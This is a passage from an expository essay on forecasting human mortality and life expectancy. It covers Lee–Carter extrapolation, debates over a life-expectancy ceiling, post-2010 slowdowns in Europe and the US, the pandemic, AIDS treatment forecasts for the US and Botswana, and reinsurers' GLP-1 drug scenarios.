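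The winning version models k as a random walk with no drift, so its central forecast is that death rates will stay where they were at the end of the fitting period, about 2008, with uncertainty on both sides. It did well over 15 years in which progress was slow and a pandemic raised death rates, but the same assumption would have done very badly over the twentieth century. A 15-year test can show that a model handles disturbances and divides deaths sensibly among causes, but it provides little evidence about which rate of progress to assume for the next 50 years.

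The consistent model is much less pessimistic than Wilmoth's example, because a slowly declining cause can account for a larger share of deaths without raising the total. For the same reason, the forecast by cause gives little independent evidence about the total. A health ministry can use it to estimate how many cancer patients to plan for if mortality follows a given path, but not to predict whether a cancer treatment will change that path.

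### Death rates lower than any on record

None of these methods has data for death rates much lower than today's. Clark's model follows a path taken from the Human Mortality Database, a collection of national life tables in which the highest life expectancies are around 85, mainly in Japan. Clark writes that there is "no data-driven trajectory path" for the very low mortality that countries may reach later, and he calls what will happen at that level an open question for the theory of mortality.

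His model still has to produce a forecast for those levels. The curves he fitted to past data become flat beyond the last observation, so without a correction, forecast life expectancy would stop rising near the highest level yet recorded. Clark instead extended the curves in a straight line, using their slope at a life expectancy of about 78. He checked this against the last 20 years in Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Spain and Italy. Death rates there had changed in nearly the same pattern across ages as his line predicted, but the line's predicted change was about 40% slower.

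The same historical data can therefore give a life expectancy ceiling near 85 or a continued rise, depending on how the forecaster extrapolates. The check against five leading countries is a good reason to prefer the rise for the next few decades, but it doesn't show how long the rise will last.

The gap in the data is easier to overlook in the Lee–Carter model, because nothing in its formula requires the curve to bend after the last observation. If death rates fall by 1% a year at every age, they will be 90% lower after 230 years, and the formula calculates that figure in the same way as next year's.

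## The slowdown in life expectancy gains

Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel (*In search of Methuselah*, 1990) worked backwards from life expectancies between 80 and 120 instead of extending death rates into the future. They calculated how far American death rates would have to fall to produce each one and asked whether medicine could plausibly bring that about. American life expectancy was then about 75. They found that death rates would have to fall by 55% at all ages for it to reach 85, and thought it highly unlikely that it would ever go higher.

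They also estimated that cures for the major degenerative diseases would lower death rates by 75%, which is more than a life expectancy of 85 requires. By the shift formula, a 75% cut adds about 14 years, which would bring American life expectancy close to 90. The limit of 85 therefore came from a judgement that medicine would not get near to curing all these diseases, not from the calculation. Someone who extrapolated from past death rates could use the same calculation to reach a different conclusion. If death rates fall by 1% a year, they will be 55% lower after about 80 years, or after about 40 years if they fall by 2% a year.

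Olshansky, Carnes and Aline Désesquelles made this kind of extrapolation themselves in 2001. According to Lee (2001), in *Letter to the Editor on Olshansky, Carnes and Desesquelles*, they found that life expectancy for men and women together would reach 85 in France by 2033 and in Japan by 2035 if French death rates kept falling as they had from 1985 to 1995. They still considered 85 the upper limit unless scientists learned to modify ageing. More recently, Olshansky told the New York Times that the maximum was 87, or 84 for men and 90 for women, according to Best Life, a lifestyle website. Like Dublin, he raised his limit, but by much less.

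### The test of 2024

In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), Olshansky and three colleagues checked the prediction against data from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains slowed in all of them except South Korea and Hong Kong, which had made their large gains only in the past 25 years.

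*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, a Lifespan.io news article, reports that the researchers defined "radical life extension" as a gain of about 0.3 years per year. *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, a press release from Olshansky's university, the University of Illinois Chicago, gives the average gain since 1990 as six and a half years. Over 29 years, that is 0.22 years per year, well short of 0.3 but close to the 0.24 of the record line since 1840. The average gain is therefore weak evidence against Oeppen and Vaupel. The slowdown within the period is better evidence, because it means the recent pace was below 0.22 in most of these places.

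Olshansky and his colleagues concluded that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men unless medicine can markedly slow ageing, according to the abstract quoted by AFAR, an American charity that funds research on ageing. Their estimates for children born in 2019 were lower:

| Place | Girls expected to reach 100 | Boys expected to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 12.8% | 4.4% |
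| United States | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Average of the ten populations | 5.1% | 1.8% |

The American figures average 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.1% in the official life table for 2024, which assumes no further progress. This suggests that the estimates reflect the death rates of 2019 and leave out any progress during the lives of children born that year. The limits of 15% and 5% are only slightly above what Hong Kong's current death rates imply. If American progress continued at its average pace since 1900, about a fifth of newborns would reach 100, so applying these limits to American children means assuming slower progress.

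The researchers also quantified Olshansky's earlier argument that each extra year of life expectancy requires a larger cut in death rates. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5% cut, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would require 20.3%. The men's figure is what the Gompertz law predicts when the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. The women's figure would fit the law only if their risk rose by about 25% a year, far more than in any ordinary life table, so that figure is doubtful evidence that progress is getting harder.

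To show how implausible radical life extension was, they calculated that it would mean about one in five Japanese women living past 120 and 6% reaching 150. The 6% figure assumes that death rates level off at ages nobody has yet reached. If death rates instead followed the Gompertz law and a fifth of women passed 120, practically none would reach 150.

Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and thinks treatments that slow ageing could break it. Critics objected mainly to the word "implausible" in the title. De Grey accepted the evidence that large gains would need breakthroughs against ageing, but said the researchers gave no grounds for calling such breakthroughs implausible. In *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024), the biologist William Mair points out that nobody put any strategy for slowing human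 ageing into practice between 1990 and 2019. Death rates from those years therefore can't show whether such a strategy would work.

The two sides disagree mainly about how likely a breakthrough against ageing is, and national death rates contain almost no information about that. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that someone already alive would live to 150. Austad called the 2024 paper compelling about the recent past but said it didn't affect the bet, because both had always agreed that Austad could win only if there was such a breakthrough.

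### Forecasts for people born since 1939

Gains in period life expectancy can slow for a few years without much effect on how long people actually live. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) therefore studied cohorts in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*. They used data from 23 rich countries to forecast the remaining death rates of people born between 1939 and 2000.

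For women born between 1900 and 1938, cohort life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year. If it had kept rising at that pace, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six forecasting methods gave slower gains.

| Method | Gain per year of birth, leading country | Reduction from 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| CP-splines, which extends smoothed death rates within limits set by past data | 0.29 | 37% |
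| C-STAD, which shifts and stretches the distribution of ages at death | 0.28 | 39% |
| Lee–Carter | 0.27 | 41% |
| CoDa, which forecasts the share of deaths at each age | 0.24 | 48% |
| United Nations, 2024 | 0.23 | 50% |
| Lee–Carter adapted to cohorts | 0.22 | 52% |

In the median country, forecast gains were 44% to 58% slower than before, and no cohort was forecast to live to 100 on average. The forecast progress is still substantial, at 0.22 to 0.29 years per year of birth, or two to three extra years for people born a decade later. The agreement among the six methods is weaker support for these forecasts than it seems, because all six extend past declines in death rates in some way. If medicine broke with the past, they would all be wrong in the same direction.

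But most of the slowdown has already happened. Andrade and his colleagues broke down the gains by age for Switzerland, which several methods placed among the leaders. The last column shows what would happen if future death rates fell twice as fast as forecast.

| Age | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000, forecast | Born 1939–2000, doubled progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5–20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
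| 20–40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40–60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| All ages (years gained per year of birth) | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Mortality under age 5 accounts for 54% of the slowdown, and mortality under age 20 for 70%. Everyone in these cohorts has already passed 20, so this part of the slowdown has been observed rather than forecast. Even if adult gains were double the forecast, life expectancy would rise by 0.32 years per year of birth, well below the earlier 0.52. To match the old pace, adults would have to contribute about 0.44 years, nearly four times the original forecast. In comments quoted by the Miami Herald, Pifarré i Arolas made an exception for major breakthroughs that significantly extend life.

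The table also shows that only 5% of the slowdown comes from ages over 60, where the forecast gain is 0.09 years, compared with 0.11 for the earlier cohorts. So these forecasts don't support the idea that old people are reaching a biological limit, and Andrade and his colleagues say the forecasts should not be read as evidence for or against one.

The researchers also tested whether their methods forecast lives that are too short, by applying them to people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lives are now almost fully recorded. Lee–Carter's forecasts were off by 2.4 years on average, mostly because they were too low. Its forecasts for the next twenty cohorts were 3.0 years below the old trend, so an error of the same size could explain 79% of that gap. CP-splines' forecasts were off by less than 0.4 years, which could explain only 13% of its gap. The backtest therefore makes it unlikely that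 low forecasts explain the whole slowdown, but it covers only twenty cohorts close to the end of their lives. For people born in 2000, the methods must forecast death rates at almost every age after 20, and no backtest of that length is possible yet.

### Regions where gains continued

National averages can hide places where progress has continued. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) divides 13 Western European countries into 450 regions and tracks their life expectancy from 1992 to 2019. The table shows the average gain in life expectancy, in days per year. The leading and lagging regions are the top and bottom tenths by life expectancy.

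| | Men, 1992–99 | Men, 2000–09 | Men, 2010–19 | Women, 1992–99 | Women, 2000–09 | Women, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest region | 64 | 85 | 96 | 56 | 45 | 48 |
| Leading regions | 90 | 97 | 77 | 60 | 66 | 44 |
| All regions | 101 | 100 | 65 | 72 | 68 | 40 |
| Lagging regions | 129 | 106 | 59 | 94 | 75 | 39 |

In the 1990s the lagging regions were catching up fast with the leaders. By the 2010s their gains had fallen by more than half, while the leaders' gains had fallen much less. Bonnet and his colleagues describe the leaders' progress as remarkably stable and conclude that human life expectancy has not yet reached its limits.

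"Stable" is too favorable a description for women, whose gains in the leading regions fell by a third between the 2000s and the 2010s. Their gains were also slow to begin with. The record line rises by a quarter of a year, or 91 days, per year, but women in the highest region gained only 48 days a year in the 2010s. That is close to the 0.15 years (about 55 days) per year that Spijker and his colleagues found for the national record after 2009. Men in the highest region kept up with the record line's pace.

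The group of leading regions also changes from year to year, as the record-holding countries did. Gains slowed in the regions that led in the 1990s, and other regions overtook them. Between 2005 and 2019, the western part of inner London rose from 132nd to first in male life expectancy. Some of that rise may come from healthy, well-paid people moving in, which would raise the region's life expectancy without anyone living longer.

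Progress slowed most in late middle age and in places where life expectancy was already lower. Among women aged 55 to 74, the risk of dying fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s but by only 0.7% a year in the 2010s. For men of the same ages, the decline slowed from 2.0% to 1.2% a year. At ages 75 to 84, the rate of decline hardly changed, at about 1.5% a year for both sexes. This pattern doesn't fit a biological limit, which should have slowed progress first among the oldest and in the places where people live longest.

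In parts of Germany, the risk of dying between the ages of 55 and 74 rose. Bonnet and his colleagues suggest two explanations. Men in the east were young adults during the economic collapse after reunification, which may have damaged their health for life. Women in the west took up smoking later than women in other countries, so their deaths from smoking also came later.

### What slowed in Britain and the United States

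Life expectancy in England and Wales rose unusually slowly after 2011. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Europe Life Expectancy Collaborators, 2025) compared 20 countries, counting the four UK nations separately. The yearly gain in Wales fell from 0.21 to 0.06 years. The table shows the gains for some of the other countries.

| Country | Life expectancy in 2019 | Yearly gain, 1990–2011 | Yearly gain, 2011–2019 |
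|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 79.5 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Germany | 81.4 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| England | 81.7 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Norway | 83.1 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Spain | 83.2 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Sweden | 83.3 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Italy | 83.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Norway was the only one of the 20 countries where gains did not slow, even though Norwegians already lived longer than most other Europeans. The collaborators attribute the slowdown elsewhere mainly to heart disease and stroke. Reductions in deaths from these diseases added less to life expectancy after 2011 than before in every country except Greece. Progress against cancer also slowed in England and Wales, but it sped up in Norway.

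The slowdown was driven by changes in the risk factors that had helped reduce heart disease after 1980. Blood pressure and cholesterol had been improving in many countries, but after 2011 they stopped improving or got worse. Body weight rose throughout, and only smoking kept declining everywhere. The collaborators think current treatments may be approaching the limit of what they can achieve, although many people who would benefit from preventive drugs still don't receive them.

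In *The contribution of education-specific mortality trends to the life expectancy stagnation*, Zazueta-Borboa, van Wissen and colleagues (2025) measured how far life expectancy in England and Wales fell short of a forecast. They used the Lee–Carter model to extend the 1999–2011 trend to 2017. Remaining life expectancy at age 30 was forecast to rise by 1.73 years for men and 1.36 for women, but it rose by only 0.41 and 0.22 respectively. The difference amounts to about 267,000 additional deaths over six years. That total depends on the base period. The forecast for men implies a gain of almost three years per decade, so a forecast based on a longer period with slower gains would have given a smaller shortfall, though still a large one.

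The losses were unequal across education groups. Women with little education accounted for 86% of the women's shortfall, and men with a medium level of education accounted for over half of the men's. If the gaps between these groups had stayed at their 2000–2010 average, the shortfall would have been about a quarter smaller. Zazueta-Borboa and colleagues think cuts in public spending after the 2008 financial crisis probably contributed, because they hit vulnerable groups hardest. *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities in the UK* also blames austerity. The timing and the unequal losses fit this explanation, but neither rules out others, such as rising obesity or alcohol use among the same groups.

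US life expectancy rose by only 0.1 years between 2010 and 2019. *The US life expectancy rebound* (Mehta, Polizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a stall in the decline of heart disease and a rise in drug overdoses. Mehta and two co-authors had argued in 2020 that heart disease mattered more, though overdoses received more attention. *US exceptionalism?* (Dowd, Doniec and colleagues, 2024) found that drug deaths rose at least threefold in some groups of working-age Americans between 2000 and 2019, and up to tenfold in others. Other rich countries had no comparable rise, but the decline in heart disease among people aged 55 to 64 also stalled in Britain.

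Better medicine might have prevented some of these deaths, but a forecaster in 2005 would have learned little about them from medical research, because they depended on the supply of opioids, diet and government budgets. Extrapolation includes such influences only as far as they affected past death rates, and it assumes that they will be about as favourable in the future.

### The pandemic years

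The COVID-19 pandemic then made the recent trend much harder to measure. American life expectancy fell from 78.8 years in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021, and recovered to 79.0 in 2024. A forecaster who extended the fall would predict a loss of 12 years per decade, while one who extended the recovery would predict a gain of almost nine.

Lee–Carter is especially sensitive to this because its usual estimate of the trend depends only on the first and last years of data. Suppose death rates have been falling by 1% a year for 30 years, and a pandemic puts them 15% above the trend in the final year. The model then estimates a decline of about 0.5% a year and starts its forecast from too high a level. After 50 years, its forecast death rates are 45% too high, which makes its forecast of life expectancy nearly four years too low.

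The Social Security actuaries leave the pandemic years out of their trends, and Bonnet and colleagues used data only up to 2019 to study long-term changes. Since its *WPP2022 Methodology*, the United Nations has counted deaths from epidemics, wars and disasters as "crisis" mortality so that they need not distort the underlying trend. All these choices treat the pandemic as an interruption that will not change the later pace of progress.

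So far the evidence mostly supports them. Global life expectancy was 73.3 years in 2023, just below the 73.4 of 2019, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). England returned to its 2019 level by 2024, and The King's Fund, a health policy charity, reports a further rise in provisional data for 2025. But a country that has only returned to its 2019 level is still behind its earlier trend. If death rates would otherwise have fallen by 1% a year, a country that only regained its 2019 rates in 2024 still had death rates about 5% higher than they would have been.

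Mehta and colleagues likewise describe the record US life expectancy of 2024 as a recovery. Deaths from heart disease per 100,000 people rose from 161 in 2019 to 174 in 2021, then fell to 158 in 2024, barely below the 2019 rate. Overdose deaths peaked at 34 per 100,000 and fell to 24, slightly above the 2019 rate of 23. Only deaths from cancer and respiratory disease fell almost continuously, with the cancer rate going from 146 to 139. The provisional death rate for 2025 is lower again, but one more year is not enough to distinguish a lasting improvement from the end of the recovery.

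### A limit or a pause

The slowdown in cohort life expectancy and the slowdown after 2010 have different causes, and only the first is certain to last. Child deaths in rich countries are already so rare that no medical discovery can repeat the early twentieth century's gains at those ages. Gains at older ages can speed up again, because most deaths now occur at older ages and death rates there are still far from zero.

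Bonnet and colleagues compare the present slowdown with the stall of the 1960s, which ended when deaths from heart disease began to fall. They suggest that advances against cancer and dementia could end the current slowdown. The comparison is a reasonable argument against treating a stall as permanent, but it rests on a single precedent and doesn't show when the next advance might come. The earlier American plateau lasted about fourteen years. The European slowdown had lasted only eight when the pandemic began, which was too short to tell whether it was more than a similar pause.

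Official forecasters have mostly assumed that life expectancy will keep rising, but more slowly. The United Nations' 2024 projections, quoted by Longevity Alliance, show global life expectancy rising from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054. This is 0.14 years per year, about half the pace since 1995. As in the cohort forecasts, part of the slowdown is arithmetic, because many poorer countries have already made much of their progress against child deaths.

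For a single country, the choice of base period can matter more than the choice of method. Over 50 years, England's life expectancy would rise by 12.5 years at the pace of 1990–2011, by 3.5 at the pace of 2011–2019, and by 10 at the average pace of the whole period. The Office for National Statistics sets its assumptions for the United Kingdom after analysing past death rates and consulting outside experts. In its main projection, women's life expectancy rises by 5 years by 2074, which is much closer to the pace of 2011–2019 than to that of 1990–2011.

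## Forecasting from a known drug: AIDS treatment and weight-loss injections

Forecasters can start from a particular treatment instead of relying entirely on a base period. They take its effect on death rates from clinical trials, multiply this by the share of people likely to take it, and subtract the result from a baseline forecast. This lets them use information that past death rates don't contain, such as the results of a recent trial. But they also have to predict how many people will get the treatment and how long they will stay on it, which depends on prices and habits as well as on medicine.

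AIDS is a good test of this approach because the treatment was very effective and reached different countries at very different times.

### AIDS deaths in the United States

AZT, the first drug against HIV, came into use in 1987. American AIDS deaths still kept rising until 1995, when they peaked at 50,628, according to *HIV Surveillance*, a report by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 1996 doctors began prescribing several drugs in combination. Deaths fell by 42% from 1996 to 1997 and by another 20% the next year, to a little over 17,000, according to Relias Media's *CDC reports 10% increase in people living with AIDS*. New AIDS cases were falling too, but the CDC's *HIV Surveillance Supplemental Report* concludes that deaths fell considerably more in 1996 and 1997 than the drop in new cases could explain.

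The decline then stopped, and deaths averaged 17,489 a year from 1999 to 2008. A forecaster who had extended the 1995–98 decline of about 30% a year would have expected fewer than 500 deaths in 2008. A new drug lowers the death rate while patients are switching to it. After that, deaths fall further only if the drug reaches more patients or a better one replaces it. At the end of 2008, one in five Americans with HIV still didn't know they had it.

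### What forecasters expected in Botswana

AIDS caused only about 2% of American deaths in 1995, so treatment made little difference to national life expectancy. In Botswana, where about a third of adults had HIV, any forecast of life expectancy depended mainly on the epidemic. The United Nations Population Division's *World Population Prospects* (2001) gave life expectancy with and without AIDS. The last column shows later figures for the same periods.

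| Period | With AIDS | Without AIDS | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 44.4 | 67.6 | 56.3 |
| 2000–05 | 36.1 | 69.7 | about 40 (for 2005) |
| 2010–15 | 43.0 | 73.0 | 61.2 (for 2013) |

The first two later figures come from *The impact of AIDS* (2006), an online factfile, and the third from World Bank data in HistorySaid's *Botswana Highest Life Expectancy*. The projection for 2010–15 was about 18 years too low. Karen Stanecki, a researcher at the US Census Bureau, gave an even lower forecast at an AIDS conference in Durban in 2000. She predicted that life expectancy in Botswana would be 29 by 2010, according to NNBW's *AIDS expected to cut life expectancy to 30 in parts of Africa*.

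The UN demographers projected how many people would become infected each year, and their summary of the method doesn't mention treatment. Combination therapy had existed for about five years by then. But according to the news report from Durban, the drugs cost too much for most of the world's patients, and poor countries lacked the clinics to deliver them. In its summary of the UN projections, the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, called AIDS "an intractable disease".

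The same news report also gave signs that access might improve. Five drug companies had promised to lower their prices in poor countries. The Gates Foundation pledged $50 million to strengthen Botswana's health care, and the drug company Merck promised to match it, mostly with medicines. A forecaster who trusted these pledges would still have had to guess how many patients they would reach. The forecast life expectancy for 2010–15 was 43 years with no allowance for treatment and 73 years without AIDS. Actual life expectancy was about three-fifths of the way from the first figure to the second.

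Treatment doesn't explain the whole error. The UN estimated life expectancy for 1995–2000, then the recent past, at 44.4 years, and a later estimate for the same period was 12 years higher. Few people in Botswana were receiving combination therapy in those years, so the difference must come mainly from how demographers estimated the epidemic. The revised figures still had life expectancy falling to about 40 by 2005, so the correction did not improve the outlook much. Other improvements in health also contributed to the recovery. Friends of the Global Fight's *Growth in Life Expectancy* (2023) attributes the gains in Botswana and six other African countries only partly to programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria.

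Population forecasts were wrong too. In 2001 the UN expected Botswana's population to grow by 37% between 2000 and 2050. *The Population in Selected Age Groups, by Country, 2000 and 2050* (2003) instead projected a 20% decline, from 1.73 million to 1.38 million. The actual population had reached about 2.4 million by 2022.

The United Nations later stated in its *World Population 2004 chart* that the projected rise in life expectancy in the poorest countries depends on effective programmes to prevent and treat HIV.

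### Discovery and access

Researchers developed an effective combination of HIV drugs nine years after the first one, and AIDS deaths in the United States then fell by two-thirds within about two years. Worldwide, AIDS deaths peaked at about 2 million a year around 2004, eight years after the combination arrived, and fell to about 600,000 by 2022, according to Our World in Data's *HIV antiretroviral therapy saves over a million lives each year*. About 31 million people were receiving treatment in 2023, according to Human Progress' *HIV Progress Raises Life Expectancy in Africa*.

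In 1996, a forecaster who knew exactly how well the new AIDS therapy worked could have predicted the fall in American AIDS deaths quite well. The same knowledge would have been little help in forecasting deaths in Botswana in 2005, where the outcome depended on drug prices, foreign aid and the number of clinics. Forecasts based on a treatment therefore need separate estimates of how well it works and how fast it spreads, and the speed of its spread can be much harder to estimate.

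### Do weight-loss drugs prevent deaths?

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and makes people feel full. Doctors have prescribed them for diabetes since 2005, but demand grew quickly after American regulators approved a more powerful one, semaglutide, for weight loss in 2021. In trials, patients lost about 15% of their weight on semaglutide and over 20% on tirzepatide, which also imitates a second hormone. By 2024 more than 4% of American adults were taking GLP-1 drugs, five times the share five years earlier, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Swiss Re study*.

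The main trial evidence on deaths comes from SELECT, which tested weekly semaglutide in overweight or obese adults who had heart disease but not diabetes. Russell, Gaskell and colleagues (2025) report in *RGA GLP-1 Study* that semaglutide reduced major events such as heart attacks and strokes by 20% and deaths from all causes by 19%. These patients were at high risk of the deaths that the drug seems best at preventing, so the effect is probably smaller in obese people with healthy hearts.

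Munich Re's *GLP-1 therapies and mortality risk* covered a wider population, using prescription and death records for 41 million Americans. People who took the drugs died at lower rates than similar people who did not, whether or not they had diabetes, but the difference was smaller after age 60. The researchers matched the two groups on demographic characteristics and past heart problems, but could not randomly assign people to take the drugs. Some of the difference may therefore be due to people who obtain an expensive new drug tending to look after their health in other ways.

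### Forecasts by reinsurers

Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, have used this evidence to forecast national death rates. Swiss Re's *GLP-1 drugs may reduce mortality by up to 6.4% in the US* (2025) and Russell and his colleagues at Reinsurance Group of America (RGA) each give three scenarios for 2045. The table shows how much the drugs would lower death rates from all causes.

| Forecast | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
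|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re, United States | 2.3% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| RGA, United States | 1.0% | 3.5% | 8.8% |
| Swiss Re, United Kingdom | 1.8% | 3.2% | 5.1% |

RGA's central forecast for the United Kingdom is 2.0%, well below Swiss Re's. Munich Re forecasts an improvement of 0.2% to 0.5% a year over 20 years, which adds up to between 4% and 10%.

Under the shift formula, Swiss Re's central figure for the United States would mean a gain of about five months in life expectancy. RGA's range runs from about five weeks to eleven months. Even the largest of these gains is much smaller than the gain from curing cancer would be.

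The scenarios differ mainly in how people use the drugs. In Swiss Re's central scenario, most users are obese or very overweight, uptake starts slowly, accelerates and then levels off, and many users lose weight but regain it. In the pessimistic scenario, the drugs go mostly to patients for whom other treatments have failed. In the optimistic scenario, many people take the drugs for years, keep the weight off and change how they live. Swiss Re's announcement gives no percentages for uptake or adherence, so outsiders cannot easily check whether these assumptions are reasonable.

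RGA's model also accounts for how long people stay on the drugs, how fast they regain weight after stopping, and a small benefit beyond weight loss. Without the drugs, obesity among Americans without diabetes would rise from 43% to 49% by 2045. In the model's central scenario, the drugs make the 2045 rate about 12% lower than it would otherwise be, which offsets most of the rise. Death rates fall most between the ages of 45 and 59 and least after 85, when fewer people take the drugs. This limits the effect on life expectancy, because at 2024 American death rates about 7% of 30-year-olds would die between 45 and 59, while over 40% would die after 85.

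Swiss Re's *The future of metabolic health and weight loss drugs* acknowledges that longer lives help reinsurers by reducing life insurance claims but hurt them by increasing the cost of pensions. Reinsurers also advise other insurers on how to price customers who take the drugs, which gives them a reason to present the drugs as important. The assumptions in their own accounts are therefore informative. In late 2025, RGA's chief risk officer, Jonathan Porter, told investment analysts that the drugs had not led the company to make any material changes to its assumptions, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Advent of Weight Loss Drugs Could Extend Retirement Savers' Lives* (2025). He said the drugs had made RGA more confident in the improvements it had already assumed.

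RGA had not changed its position by May 2026, when Russell, Gaskell and Falkous wrote in *GLP-1s and Mortality Risk* (2026) that it might still be too early for material adjustments. Most of the new developments they describe concern access to the drugs. Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, planned to begin covering them for obesity in a pilot programme, while some private insurers were cutting their coverage. A cheaper semaglutide pill went on sale in January 2026, and exclusive rights to semaglutide expired in Canada the same month. Semaglutide failed to slow cognitive decline in two trials of early Alzheimer's disease, which was a setback to hopes for a broader medical benefit.

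### From a 19% trial effect to a 1% national effect

A drug that cut everyone's death rate by 19% would add about two years to life expectancy. The effect of GLP-1 drugs on the whole population will be much smaller, because not everyone is eligible, many eligible people won't take them, and many who start will stop. RGA's *Evaluating Biometric Trend Drivers* describes a simple first estimate, which multiplies the eligible share of the population by the trial effect and then reduces the result to account for incomplete uptake.

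Suppose people with obesity account for 40% of American deaths, about their share of the adult population, and the drug would reduce all their death rates by 19%. Suppose also that 30% of them start taking it and that 60% of those users soon stop. The stopping rate is based on Munich Re's data, in which fewer than 40% of users without diabetes were still taking the drug after a year.

| Assumption | Calculation | Fall in national death rate |
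|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible takes the drug permanently | 40% × 19% | 7.6% |
| Only 30% start, and none of them stop | 7.6% × 30% | 2.3% |
| 60% of those who start soon stop and lose the whole benefit | 2.3% × 40% | 0.9% |
| Those who stop keep a third of the benefit | 2.3% × 60% | 1.4% |

The last row is based on a trial that Russell and his colleagues describe, in which patients stopped taking semaglutide after losing 17.3% of their weight. A year later they had regained about two-thirds of the lost weight, and their blood pressure and cholesterol had moved back towards their earlier levels. A third of the benefit may therefore be too high an estimate for people who stopped long ago. But trial results usually include patients who stopped taking the drug, so the 19% may already reflect some of this lost benefit.

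A fall of 1.4% would add about seven weeks to life expectancy. With the same inputs, reaching Swiss Re's central figure of 4.0% would require slightly more than half of all people with obesity to be getting the full trial benefit in 2045. Fewer would be enough if overweight people who aren't obese also took the drugs, as Swiss Re assumes some will. Munich Re observes that use today is far from permanent, but cheaper pills with fewer side effects could change that. As with AIDS treatment, the forecast depends more on use than on the trial result. Lowering the trial effect from 19% to 15% would reduce the fall from 1.4% to 1.1%, while raising the share who start the drugs from 30% to 60% would double the original 1.4%.

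### Counting the same progress twice

After estimating a drug's effect, forecasters must decide whether to add it to the baseline. A baseline that extends a past trend already includes the average effect of earlier new drugs, as the drift term in the Lee–Carter model does. A new drug may therefore be part of the progress that the baseline assumes.

Suppose death rates fell by 18% over the past 20 years, or 1% a year, because five new treatments each lowered them by about 4%. If five similar treatments arrive over the next 20 years, death rates will fall by another 18%.

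| Method | Forecast fall over the next 20 years |
|---|---|
| Extend the past trend | 18% |
| Extend the trend and add the first new drug | 21% |
| Extend the trend and add each new drug as it arrives | 33% |

A forecaster who adds the effect of every drug predicts nearly twice the actual progress. This mistake is easy to make because each added effect is small and supported by good trial evidence.

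RGA advises forecasters to raise the forecast if a drug will bring more progress than the baseline already assumes, though usually by less than the drug's full effect. It advises leaving the forecast unchanged if the drug provides just the progress needed to meet the baseline, and lowering it if the drug and other known sources of progress together fall short of the baseline.

Past trends for particular diseases help tell these situations apart. Death rates from many cancers have fallen steadily for years, so a forecast that extends the trend already includes the effect of another good cancer drug. RGA contrasts this with dementia, where an effective treatment would clearly break with the past. Weight-loss drugs are harder to classify. They act largely on heart disease, where earlier treatments produced a long decline in death rates that later stalled. They would also counteract obesity,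 whose rise slowed past progress. Russell and his colleagues cite a study that found rising body weight reduced the yearly improvement in American death rates by more than half a percentage point between 1988 and 2011.

The choice of base period therefore matters here too. Forecasters who extend the slow progress of 2010–2019 have a good case for adding at least part of the drugs' effect, because obesity rose in that decade and progress against heart disease stalled. The case is much weaker for those who extend the average since 1900, which already includes the gains from antibiotics and the fall in heart disease. Swiss Re's central forecast for the United States implies that the drugs would lower death rates by about 0.2% a year, which would account for over a quarter of the 0.73% annual decline that the Social Security actuaries already assume.

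RGA and Munich Re both treat the drugs mainly as support for existing assumptions. This is reasonable, but it could make those assumptions hard to disprove. If each successful drug only confirms the forecast, a long period without one should lower it.

### Progress in waves

In *The future of life expectancy* (2023), Swiss Re Institute expects progress to come in waves, in which new treatments and healthier habits spread through a country and lower death rates quickly for a time, and then progress slows until something else speeds it up. The last large wave came from better treatment of heart disease and less smoking, and ended around 2010. *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026), by the British Government Actuary's Department, describes similar waves in the United Kingdom.

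The Swiss Re Institute expected the next wave soon because progress had come in cycles, although it noted that the current slowdown had lasted longer than most earlier ones. But each wave had its own causes, so the timing of past waves is a poor guide to when the next will start.

Swiss Re quickly changed its view of where the next wave of mortality improvement would come from. In 2023 it expected the largest gains from cancer diagnosis and treatment and only "a small positive impact" from weight-loss drugs and surgery. Two years later it wrote that the drugs could start a new wave. They would probably have to be combined with other advances, because Swiss Re's central forecast for Britain is a 3.2% fall in death rates over 20 years. That is about 0.16% a year, roughly a seventh of the 1.1% that official British projections assume in the long run.

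RGA recommends combining the two methods by modeling a few important drugs explicitly for the near future, then gradually returning to a long-term average rate of progress. Most of the drugs that will affect death rates in the next ten or twenty years are probably already in use or in trials. Many of the important treatments after that may not exist yet, so forecasters have no trial results for them.

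## How well past trends predict technology

Forecasters could try to allow for treatments that nobody has invented yet by extrapolating the rate at which technology improves. The usual example is computer chips. Gordon Moore, who once ran Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, and for decades it roughly did. If medical technology improved as steadily, a forecaster could estimate how much better treatments will be in 2050 without knowing what they are.

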